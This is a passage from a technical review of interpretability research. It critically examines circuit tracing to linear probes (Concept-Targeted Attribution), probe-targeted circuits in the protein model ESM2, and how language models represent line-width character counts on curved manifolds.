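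| | "Insult" feature | "Content moderation" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe score | 2 | 0 |
| Contribution to the logit for "removed" | 1 | 3.6 |

A graph that ends at "removed" gives the insult feature 22% of the credit, and pruning might remove that feature from a graph with hundreds of features. A graph that ends at the probe contains only the insult feature. The model can therefore represent the message's toxicity without expressing it in the next word, and a graph for that word may not show how the model represents it.

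CTA requires only a small change to the calculation. To trace a logit, researchers start a backward pass from the final residual stream, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains. To trace a probe score, they start it from the probe's layer, using the probe direction w. The edge from a feature s to the probe is then

A(s→probe) = z_s Σ_k w · (J_k d_{s,k})

This is the earlier edge formula with w in place of the target feature's encoder vector. J_k now maps each write to the token and layer where the probe reads. The sum stops at the probe's layer, so features in later layers can't appear in the graph. Frozen attention, error nodes and pruning work as before and have the same drawbacks.

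An SAE can also split a probe score into features, but only into those at the probe's layer. A CTA graph traces the score back through the earlier layers to the words of the prompt.

### Four properties and eight probes

Palit and colleagues tested CTA on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using existing CLTs. They trained probes for four properties at every layer and then chose one layer for each property and model:

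| Property | Examples that the probe separates | Gemma: layer and accuracy | Llama: layer and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic sentences and inoffensive rewrites | 22, 90.0% | 14, 90.9% |
| Sentiment | Favourable and unfavourable film reviews | 21, 80.1% | 15, 63.0% |
| Reasoning | Questions that need several facts and questions that need one | 15, 87.6% | 9, 76.5% |
| Truthfulness | True and false statements, for example about cities | 14, 88.2% | 1, 55.2% |

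Each probe direction is the difference between the average last-token activations of 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples, rescaled to length 1. The probe's layer is the belief point, where the score rises most steeply, provided accuracy there is close to its peak.

The model probably computes toxicity before this layer. The probes could already read toxicity accurately from early layers in both models, and the features that best predict Gemma's toxicity score are in layer 0. The steep rise at layer 22 may only mean that the model amplifies a signal already present in earlier layers.

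Palit and colleagues traced the unadjusted directions, but before measuring accuracy they adjusted each one for correlations between activations, which usually makes a classifier more accurate. The accuracies in the table therefore don't quite apply to the directions traced in the graphs.

They also say that they made the four directions perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each direction its overlap with the earlier ones:

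w₂′ = w₂ − (w₂·w₁ / ‖w₁‖²) w₁

After this procedure, the largest cosine similarity between any two directions was 0.069, which they take as confirmation that the model represents the properties separately. But the procedure would produce this result for almost any directions. If w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.8 before the subtraction and 0 after it. The similarities before the procedure would be better evidence, but they would also need a baseline, because two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. According to the appendix, they used the raw differences between averages for all the graphs, so this problem may not affect the ablation results.

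### Ablating one graph's features

For each prompt, Palit and colleagues built two graphs, one ending at the probe score and the other at the next token's logit. They then separately ablated the features found only in the probe graph, those found only in the logit graph, and those found in both. The table gives the average probe score after each ablation, with the flip rate in brackets. The flip rate here is the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed.

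| | Original score | Without probe-only features | Without logit-only features | Without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Gemma, sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Gemma, reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
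| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama, sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Llama, reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

The most striking result is for toxicity in Gemma, where ablating about 190 probe-only features removed 60% of the probe's score and never changed the next token, whereas ablating about 347 logit-only features changed the next token every time and barely affected the score. Palit and colleagues call this a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for two functions that can each be damaged without damaging the other. They conclude that "knowing and saying" depend on separate circuits.

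Truthfulness in Gemma fits this conclusion less well. Ablating the probe-only features lowered the score by only 29% and changed a quarter of the next tokens, while ablating the shared features lowered the score by 93% and changed two-thirds of the tokens. For truthfulness in Llama, the probe was barely better than chance and its graph had only about 11 probe-only features. Ablating them had no measurable effect, so this case can't support a dissociation.

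The reasoning probe in Gemma gave a negative score on every test prompt, so the ablation weakened a signal that reasoning was absent. For sentiment in Llama, the ablation changed the score from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues say that it correctly reduced the size of a negative score, but the new score is five times as large and has the opposite sign, so the ablation must have done more than remove the evidence for a negative review.

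The number of prompts is also unclear. The paper reports 50 per property, but no whole number of flips out of 50 gives 25% or 67%, so those rates must come from a different number of prompts, possibly 12. Even with 50 prompts, seeing no flips would be compatible with a true flip rate of up to about 6%.

### How much of the dissociation is built in

Palit and colleagues chose the probe-only features because the graphs gave them a large effect on the probe score and too small an effect on the logit to survive pruning. They then showed that ablating these features changes the score and not the token. A result like this can occur even if most of the model's features serve both purposes. Suppose there are five features:

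| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the probe score | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Effect on the logit | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If each graph keeps the features with an effect of at least 3, A is the only feature unique to the probe's graph and E is the only one unique to the logit's graph. Removing A lowers the score by 5 and the logit by 1, while removing E lowers the score by 1 and the logit by 5. B, C and D contribute substantially to both targets, even though these results look like a double dissociation.

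The real graphs also overlap considerably. In Gemma, 46% to 60% of the features in the probe graphs were also in the logit graphs. For toxicity, the roughly 166 shared features had a slightly larger effect on the score than the 190 probe-only features. This seems to conflict with the paper's statement that the two circuits are "causally non-overlapping".

The probe's position exaggerates the other half of the dissociation. The truthfulness probe in Gemma reads layer 14, so features in the eleven later layers can appear in a logit graph but cannot change the probe's score. In Llama, where the truthfulness probe reads layer 1, the logit graphs had about 371 features and the probe graphs about 23, so most of the logit features were probably in later layers. Ablating those later features could not have affected the probe, however the model processes truth. A fairer test would ablate only the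 logit features that come before the probe.

The experiment also has no comparison with random features, so ablating hundreds of features could have changed the next token simply by damaging the model. The probe-only ablations are partial evidence against this, because for toxicity in Llama they removed more features (about 244) than the logit-only ablations (about 203) and still changed no tokens. But the probe-only features were chosen for having little effect on the token, so they are not a neutral comparison.

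The ablations do show that the graphs are good at predicting which features raise the probe's score in the real model. These predictions could easily have been wrong, because the graphs freeze attention and replace the MLP blocks with a CLT, but they seem to have been right on toxicity in particular. This supports using CTA to explain a probe score, which is a more modest claim than that the model has separate circuits for knowing and saying.

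### Whether the model uses the probe-only features

The next token was also a poor measure of the model's answers about a property. After a sentence from a film review, the most likely next token usually has little to do with whether the review was favourable. Ablating a sentiment feature there can leave the token unchanged, even if the model would use that feature when asked for the reviewer's opinion.

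The separation is much less clear when the output does depend on the property. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the model had to answer "True" or "False". Ablating 16 features chosen for their contribution to a truth probe changed almost as many answers as ablating the whole probe direction.

The probe-only features might carry information that the model will use later, for example if somebody asks whether the quoted message was abusive. Or they might raise the probe score without affecting anything the model does. The ablations can't separate these possibilities, because both predict a lower score and an unchanged token. Jin and Harrasse (2026) sum up the problem as "Decodable ≠ used ≠ real" in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, a talk co-presented by the paper's senior author, and present circuit tracing as a way to recover the features that a model actually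 uses. But a graph that ends at a probe has the same weakness as the probe, since it explains how information became readable without showing what happens to it afterwards.

A direct test would be to let the model finish the harassment report, then ask it whether the quoted message was abusive. If ablating the probe-only features left the word "removed" unchanged but changed the answer, the model would have represented something that it used but had not yet written. If neither changed, the features would look more like readouts. Palit and colleagues did not run this test. Their toxicity data also consisted of toxic sentences and their rewrites, so the example of a quoted message in a neutral report is only an illustration.

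For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the features are readouts. Marks and colleagues had already traced the circuit behind a linear classifier in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), using SAEs on the small model Pythia-70M. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers read the texts that activated each of the circuit's 67 features, judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession, and ablated those.

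| Accuracy on balanced data | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After retraining as well | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is whichever of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses the classifier labels least accurately. Accuracy on this group is a stronger test than the double dissociation because Marks and colleagues chose the features by reading them, without any biographies of female professors or male nurses, and then measured accuracy on those two groups. They learned something about the classifier from the circuit that they could not have learned from its training data.

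### What the features detect

Palit and colleagues also used the features in each probe graph to predict how far the prompt's score was above or below the probe's threshold. For each property, they took 100 prompts and recorded which of the 100 most active features were present in each graph.

This worked best for toxicity, where the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.66 at every layer and reached 0.86 at layer 10. Two features in layer 0 accounted for most of the predicted score. One is active on insults about people's intelligence or sanity, and the other on strong swear words and slurs. Palit and colleagues chose pairs of sentences on the same topic so that the probe would detect harmful intent and not keywords. But making a sentence inoffensive mostly means replacing its offensive words, and the two features respond to those words. The probe may therefore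 detect toxic vocabulary. It would then give a high score to a quoted insult whether or not the model represented somebody as being harassed.

For sentiment, the list of features present in a prompt explained at most 23% of the variance in the probe's score, and only 8% at the probe's own layer. The most informative feature was present in 87 of the 100 prompts and about equally active on favourable and unfavourable reviews, so it seems to detect that the text is a review. Another feature responds to positive superlatives, but also to the same words in names. A third responds to expressions of surprise, regret and suspicion, which are more common in negative reviews. The probe is still 80% accurate, so it must rely mostly on how strongly the features are active, or on combinations of features that the list doesn't capture.

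Feature 4345 in layer 0, which is active on both kinds of review, is also the feature that supposedly detects swear words and slurs. Fewer than 87% of film reviews contain slurs, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong or incomplete. The feature may be strongly active on slurs and weakly active on many other things, which its description would miss because researchers write these descriptions from the texts with the highest activations. A graph with readable labels can therefore give a false impression of what a probe responds to.

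The truthfulness features have a similar problem. Palit and colleagues describe one as a falsehood detector because it predicts a lower score and is active on place names. But "The capital of France is Paris" contains as many place names as "The capital of France is Berlin". A place-name feature can't distinguish the two sentences unless it is more active on the wrong name, and a list of which features are present would not show that.

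For reasoning, one feature appeared in the graphs of 71 prompts that needed several facts and in no graph for a prompt that needed only one. It is active on comparisons between two options, such as "formal or casual". The two kinds of question came from different datasets, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, so the feature may reflect how the questions are phrased. Sahoo and colleagues' probes for types of reasoning had the same weakness. The graph is useful here because it shows what shortcut the probe might be using, which can't be seen from the probe's accuracy of 87.6%.

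Palit and colleagues also report that the most predictive features appear in 6 to 21 times as many graphs as a random feature, and call them a stable core beneath circuits that otherwise vary from prompt to prompt. Some of this difference comes from how they chose the features. A feature that appears in only one or two of 100 graphs can't do much to predict the other scores, so the most predictive features were bound to be fairly common. A better check would be to choose the features on half of the prompts, count them on the other half, and compare them with equally active features that don't predict the score.

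### Predicting a probe's accuracy from the shape of its graph

In another experiment, Palit and colleagues trained a model to predict a probe's accuracy at a given layer from the shape of its graphs alone, ignoring what the features mean. They built probe graphs at every layer of Gemma and computed 35 statistics for each, such as the number of nodes, the strength of the strongest edge, and how concentrated the influence on the score is in a few nodes. The model used the average of each statistic over 100 prompts, which left about 100 data points, one for each combination of property and layer.

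| Method | Rank correlation (ρ) | R² | ρ after subtracting each property's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the layer | 0.08 | −0.19 | 0.59 |
| Ridge regression | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

R² is the share of the variance in accuracy that the predictions explain, and it is negative when the predictions do worse than always guessing the mean. Layers with more accurate probes tended to have denser graphs, stronger edges, and influence more concentrated in a few nodes. This pattern was clearest for toxicity, and for truthfulness only density differed significantly.

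The way they divided the data makes the high correlation of 0.91 easier to achieve. They kept each combination of property and layer entirely in the training set or the test set, but the trees could still learn about layer 13 from layers 12 and 14. From the middle layers on, graphs at neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features, at least on the example prompts they plotted, and probe accuracy changes gradually with depth. If they divided the data at random into five parts, a test layer had at least one neighbour in the training set about 96% of the time. The trees could then do well by recognising which training layers a graph resembles and predicting the same probe accuracy.

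Palit and colleagues point out that the trees did far better than a baseline that uses only the layer. The gap is smaller in the last column, where depth alone gives a correlation of 0.59 after differences in the properties' average accuracies are removed. They also shuffled the accuracies 200 times and never got a correlation close to the real one, but shuffling also destroys the similarity between neighbouring layers, so this test can't rule out copying.

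Leaving out a whole property is a better test, because the trees can't rely on neighbouring layers of the same property. In Gemma, the correlation was still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning, which suggests that graph shape carries some information about accuracy. In Llama, the correlation ranged from −0.74 to 0.48. The trees did well in Llama when they were trained on the first eight layers and tested on the last eight (ρ = 0.90), but they relied mainly on the number of prompt tokens in the graph, which doesn't sound like a sign of a well-formed concept.

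The prediction also has no clear use. Researchers need a probe direction to build a CTA graph, and they need labels to find that direction. This conflicts with Palit and colleagues' suggestion that graph shape could show how well a model has learned a concept without a probe or labels. Once researchers have the probe and labels, measuring the probe's accuracy on held-out examples takes almost no extra work.

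### Circuits for probes in a protein model

Some models have no next-token prediction that answers the question a researcher cares about. ESM2 is a protein language model, which learns to fill in missing amino acids, but biologists mostly use its activations to predict what a whole protein does. In Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, the graphs therefore also lead to probes. (For proteins, too, a next-token target exists in models that generate sequences, and *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* extends CLTs to one of these, ProGen3.)

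Their method, ProtoMech, uses a CLT with 3,200 features for each of the six layers of an 8-million-parameter ESM2. For each family of related proteins, Tsui and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on the output of the last MLP block, averaged over the protein. To predict how well mutated versions of a protein work, they trained a small convolutional network on the same output. The abstract's claim that ProtoMech recovers 82–89% of the original model's performance therefore refers to supervised classifiers that read ESM2's activations, not to how well the CLT reproduces ESM2's own predictions.

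To find a circuit, they scored each feature by its activation times the gradient of the probe's output:

|zᵢ · ∂y/∂zᵢ|

This accounts for how active a feature is, so it resembles ranking by contribution and avoids the main fault of ranking by alignment. They added features in order, 32 at a time, until the circuit reached either 70% of the original probe's performance or the performance of the whole CLT, whichever was lower.

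| | Protein families (F1 score) | Effects of mutations (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on ESM2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the CLT, all features | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Probe on the CLT, circuit only | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Probe on per-layer transcoders, all features | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Probe on per-layer transcoders, circuit only | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The F1 score combines the share of a family's proteins that the probe finds with the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct. The circuits for protein families contained an average of 150 of the 19,200 features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a large advantage over per-layer transcoders for families, but its advantage for mutations is small compared with the differences between proteins.

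The circuits rely on more of the original model than their size suggests. Tsui and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks but kept the original run's attention head outputs, which depend on everything the real MLP blocks had computed. When they recomputed attention from the CLT's own activations, performance dropped substantially. So about 150 features are enough to complete the computation when the original model supplies the rest. The circuits also retain 79% of the original F1 score partly because Tsui and colleagues chose to stop at 70%.

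Some circuits did better than ESM2. On families where the original probe had an F1 score below 0.5, the circuits averaged 0.43 and the original probe averaged 0.39. Tsui and colleagues suggest that sparse features filter out noise. This would help prediction, but it is a problem for explanation, because a circuit that gives different answers from the model does not describe what the model did. The difference is also small compared with the standard deviation across families, which was 0.27.

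ProtoMech comes closer than CTA to testing whether features chosen with a probe affect the model's output. Tsui and colleagues took circuits for mutation effects in seven proteins, fixed 4, 8 or 16 features at high values, and let the output layer choose up to five mutations. A separately trained network then estimated how well the new proteins would work. On four summary scores for each protein, ProtoMech matched or beat steering with per-layer transcoders in 71% of comparisons. That figure is for the best of three ways of running the CLT, and the other two reached 61% and 57%.

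The steered proteins also scored far higher than proteins with random mutations, but the comparison was uneven because the researchers used their probes to pick the 50 most promising steered proteins and chose the 50 mutants at random. In the best-performing version, a feature in an early layer affects the output only through the CLT's decoder vector for the last layer. ESM2's later layers don't process the change, so the experiment can't show that ESM2 itself uses the feature in this way.

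The individual circuits look biologically sensible. In one for protein kinases, enzymes that help to control signals in cells, a feature in layer 1 responds to the amino acid arginine. It feeds a feature in layer 3 that responds to HRD, a three-amino-acid pattern in the enzyme's active site that includes arginine. Features in layer 5 respond to the places where the enzyme binds ATP, its source of phosphate. But Tsui and colleagues drew these graphs from the five most active features in each layer, which may not be the ones that matter most to the probe. They also chose examples that had biological descriptions available.

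They also compared working and damaged versions of GB1, a bacterial protein domain that binds to antibodies. Replacing a tryptophan that GB1 needs for binding turned off two features in the graph, and the researchers take this as confirmation that the binding site was lost. But both features respond to tryptophan, so they would probably have turned off wherever that amino acid was removed. The same mutation weakened a feature for interactions between water-repelling amino acids, which help hold the protein together. This is better evidence because it links the mutation to something other than the amino acid that was replaced. To show that the probe's prediction depends on this feature, the researchers would have to restore its activation for the damaged protein and see whether the predicted binding recovers.

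## Tracing the circuit first and training probes second

Concept-Targeted Attribution starts from a probe, so researchers have to know which property they want before they can trace it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) ended up working in the opposite order in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To test how useful sparse features were, they began with only probing and patching, and made little progress. They realised afterwards that they had trained probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. An attribution graph showed which quantities the model represents separately, and new probes for those quantities then helped explain how it compares them.

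### The task and the quantities behind it

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where the lines end. This is hard for a language model because tokens don't come with character counts. In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters with the space before it, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so the model should predict the word.

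The model's computation involves four quantities:

| Quantity | Value in the example | Where the model represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Character count of the current line | 42 | Tokens of the line, from the first layers on |
| Line width | About 50 (the previous lines have 49 and 47) | Newline tokens |
| Characters remaining | About 8 | The current token, about a third of the way through the model |
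| Length of the next word | 9, with its space | The current token, in late layers |

The first probes did badly because the researchers had not separated the count from the width, had not expected the model to represent the width only at the newlines, and had started with regressions that look for a single direction.

The sparse features were also hard to interpret at first. Dozens seemed vaguely related to newlines, and reading the passages that activated them did not reveal how they differed. So the researchers took ordinary prose, removed its newlines and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The differences became clear when they averaged each feature's activation at each character count. The discovery therefore needed labelled data, as a probe would have, but the graph had narrowed down what to label.

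### Ten features from a crosscoder

The features came from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that uses one set of features to describe several layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define it by

z = ReLU(Σ E_k h_k + b)

ĥ_k = D_k z + c_k

where h_k is the activation at layer k and the sum runs over layers. Each feature has one activation but a separate decoder direction for every layer. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty that multiplies each feature's activation by the total length of its decoder directions.

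The line-break study used a "weakly causal" crosscoder with 10 million features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct it at that layer and all later ones. Unlike a cross-layer transcoder, this crosscoder also captures what attention adds to the stream, which matters because attention heads perform most of the computation in this task.

Like a cross-layer transcoder, a crosscoder avoids repeating the same feature at every layer. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical case where two features combine into a third and all three stay in the residual stream. Separate SAEs would need 13 features to describe this, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the simpler description may not match the model's own computation.

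Ten of the crosscoder's features track the character count. Each is active over a limited range of counts, and neighbouring ranges overlap, so about two are active at a time. On the word "called" in the example, one active feature covers counts of roughly 35 to 55 and the other 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that are each active when an animal is in a particular place.

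### Why an accurate linear probe did not show a straight line

The ten features suggest that the model does not store the character count as a distance along one direction, even though a linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. If the model stored the count that way, one feature that grew with the count would be enough.

A made-up representation shows how a probe can be accurate and still give the wrong picture. Suppose the model writes a count c as three numbers:

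h(c) = (cos(2πc/50), sin(2πc/50), c/50)

This is a helix that makes three full turns between 0 and 150. A linear probe that multiplies the third coordinate by 50 recovers every count exactly, so its R² is 1, but it misses the other two dimensions. Missing them causes errors when researchers intervene. A count of 25 is (−1, 0, 0.5) and a count of 50 is (1, 0, 1). Adding 0.5 along the probe direction to the vector for 25 gives (−1, 0, 1), which the probe decodes as 50, but this point isn't on the helix, so it doesn't represent any count.

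To find the real shape, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance of the 150 averages. In this six-dimensional subspace, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three directions. A reconstruction from the ten features alone follows nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's decoder direction.

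The researchers also trained 150 logistic probes, one for each count, which together give a probability for every possible value. Their root mean squared error is 5 characters. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would also correspond to an error of about 5, so the researchers could not have used accuracy to determine whether the representation was straight or curved. But each probe's average response peaks near its own count, falls off on both sides, and then rises slightly again further away. A straight representation could not produce this pattern, because a linear readout of it can only rise or fall steadily.

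A curve that bends through six dimensions lets the model keep neighbouring counts apart without very long vectors or a separate dimension for each count. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable positions would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours, and normalisation removes most of the differences in length. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

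### From token lengths to a line break

Each token's embedding encodes its length in characters, and attention heads add these lengths up. Five heads in the first layer produce most of the count, with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raise it to 0.97. Each head attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. A typical token has about four characters, so a head that attends to the newline for the first four tokens outputs a count of about 16 during that stretch. Once its attention is spread over eight tokens and no longer reaches the newline, the line has at least twelve tokens, and the head outputs about 48. The heads also correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The summed output of the first-layer heads forms a curve, though no single head's output does.

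The next step compares the count with the width. Standard attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so the researchers used an extension that splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current token and one at the token it attends to. The strongest pair joined a feature for a current count of 35 to 50 with a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters. The researchers used this pair to find the heads that make the comparison.

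Probes then showed what these "boundary heads" do. An attention head scores the match between a current token x and an earlier token y as

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

where W_Q and W_K are matrices in the model's weights. The researchers trained 150 more probes for line width, multiplied the count probes by W_Q and the width probes by W_K, and compared the results. The head had turned one curve relative to the other, so that each count lined up with a slightly larger width. Another head in the same layer, chosen at random, did not do this.

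A circle is enough to show why this works. Suppose a count c lies at an angle of 2c degrees and a width k at 2k degrees, and the head turns the count forward by 10 degrees. The score is then

cos(2(k − c − 5)°)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 whenever five characters remain, whether the width is 50 or 100. If count and width were each a distance along a line, the score would be proportional to c × k, which keeps growing along the line and has no peak near the boundary. This is why the model needs a curve, and a researcher who used only the linear probe would have missed this reason. The circle gives a broad peak, with a score of 0.64 when 30 characters remain. The real curve has extra dimensions, which let it bend more sharply.

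The model uses about three boundary heads in the same layer, each with a different offset. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the sum of the heads separates all the values in the relevant range. These sums form a curve, and two dimensions account for 92% of their variance.

In late layers, the model combines the number of characters remaining on the line with the length of the next word. The most influential feature in the example's graph is active when the next word would not fit. Its two largest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and one for an approaching line boundary. Characters remaining and word length occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so their sum places each pair of values at a separate point, and a flat boundary divides the pairs where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A boundary fitted to the averages predicted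 newlines on real text with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the error arises because the researchers used the true next word, while the model may have predicted a different one.

The account is incomplete. The researchers did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles words that span several tokens. They also relied on features alone for the part that chooses the next word.

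### Changing the count and fooling the counter

Gurnee and colleagues tested the count subspace by ablating it at one early layer. The model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline, and ablating a random subspace of the same size did not have this effect. This shows that the model needs something in the subspace to predict newlines, but not that it uses the position on the curve as a count.

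Substituting another count is a better test. If μ₄₂ is the average activation at a count of 42 and μ_c the average at another count, the edited activation is

h̃ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The researchers made this change on the last two words of the aluminum example, in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether the model broke the line. A similar edit in the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining also controlled the newline. Unlike a step along a regression direction, these edits move the activation from one point on the curve to another.

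The researchers also used the mechanism to predict mistakes, which they call "visual illusions". Some of the counting heads attend from one newline to the previous one, but in records of code changes they also attend to the string "@@", which can mark a new starting point. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length should therefore disturb the count. The insertion drew the heads' attention and disrupted the newline prediction, which originally had a probability of 0.79.

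They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect and left the newline as the most likely token. The few that badly disrupted the newline prediction, such as ">>", "}}" and "||", mostly looked like code or separators, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to do more damage. Some of this effect could arise because the strings make the prose look like code, which may follow different line-break rules. The "@@" result is still strong evidence, because the researchers predicted an error on unusual text from what particular heads do, without fitting anything to that text.

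### Line breaks in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers first asked whether open models count in the same way. In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), Sinii and Balagansky wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and trained linear probes for the character count at every layer of seven models. The accuracy column shows how often a model's most likely token contained a newline where one belonged. The last column shows the share of the averages' variance that three directions capture.

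| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (family) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (family) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

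A probe can read the count in most of these models, but only at later layers than in Claude, where a probe worked after layer 1. Three directions usually capture what took six in Claude. Size doesn't explain which models can do the task, since the largest GPT-2 model reaches only 19.7%, far below the smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the difference comes from how much formatted text the models were trained on.

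Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a model does the task. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m but places far fewer newlines correctly. Gemma-3-4B does the task well, but a linear probe explains less than half of the variance in the count, so ranking models by linear probe would have put it near the bottom.

The curves are weaker evidence than they look, because PCA turns almost any sequence of gradually changing vectors into wave-like curves. T-Tech measured a period of about 155 for the three strongest models, close to the width of 150 at which the researchers had wrapped the text. The shape may therefore partly reflect the range of counts they tested.

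In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) add the interventions this reproduction lacked. They also found a helix in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 5, where a linear probe had an R² of 0.86. Two of its dimensions rotate with the count and the third rises almost steadily, much like the made-up helix above. Ablating these three dimensions made line breaks much less accurate, while ablating three random ones had almost no effect.

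They then trained the model to make its helix more regular, without training it on where newlines belong. On text up to 300 characters wide, the model's line breaks had been off by 13.5 characters on average. Training on the helix reduced this error to 7.3, and ordinary training on newlines reduced it to 4.6. But copying the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Ordinary training improved line breaks the most, yet it barely changed how well the activations fitted an ideal helix (R² rose from 0.69 to 0.73).

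Todd and colleagues see the success of their training as support for the helix account. The copying experiment limits that support because most of the improvement must have come from changes outside the three dimensions they trained. The helix seems necessary for the task, but its irregularity is not the main reason for the model's mistakes.

Chaudhari reports in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* that, in a small transformer trained on line breaks, the curve forms as the model's predictions become accurate. Ablating the subspace has no effect early in training but does more damage as the curve takes shape.

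Once Gurnee and colleagues had identified the character count as the quantity to look for, the reproductions in open models found it with probes and PCA, without starting from an attribution graph. These studies cover only the count and don't test whether the open models compare it with a width represented at the newlines.

### Features that are hard to label

Sinii and Balagansky found position features in public SAEs for Llama and Gemma 2 by measuring how much each feature's average activation varied with position. One is most active about 62 characters into a line, and another around 69. Automatic descriptions of these features often sounded plausible but missed their role in counting, probably because the passages that activate such a feature need not share a topic or wording.

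In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem is general. An SAE can describe a curve with a small group of features that are all active everywhere on it, or with many features that each cover one stretch. In practice they found a mixture, with some stretches split more finely than necessary and others covered by several redundant features. A single feature is then hard to interpret on its own, and steering with it can push the activation off the curve, as the regression direction did in the helix example. They suggest looking for groups of features by how often the features are active together or exclude each other.

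They also think curves may help explain why retrained dictionaries differ, because many sets of features can cover the same curve equally well. The features for character count seem more consistent. Gurnee and colleagues found that crosscoders of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, although some features also split by line width.

Other ordered quantities don't always have such a clear structure. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. Probes could partly predict the size of a number, with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on test data, but the averages showed no clear order. For bracket depth, one direction captured more than 90% of the variance. In the example shown from Gemma-2-2B, however, depths 2 to 10 are nearly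 identical and only depth 0 stands apart, so the direction may mostly record whether the text is inside a bracket at all. The interventions measured only how much worse the probes became, so they can't show that the models use these directions.

### What probes can show about planning

The line-break probes failed at first because they were trained on the wrong quantity, but a probe can also mislead when it succeeds. Earlier researchers trained probes to predict what a model would write later and took success as a sign of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* objects that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that always writes the same token or counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and neither requires planning.

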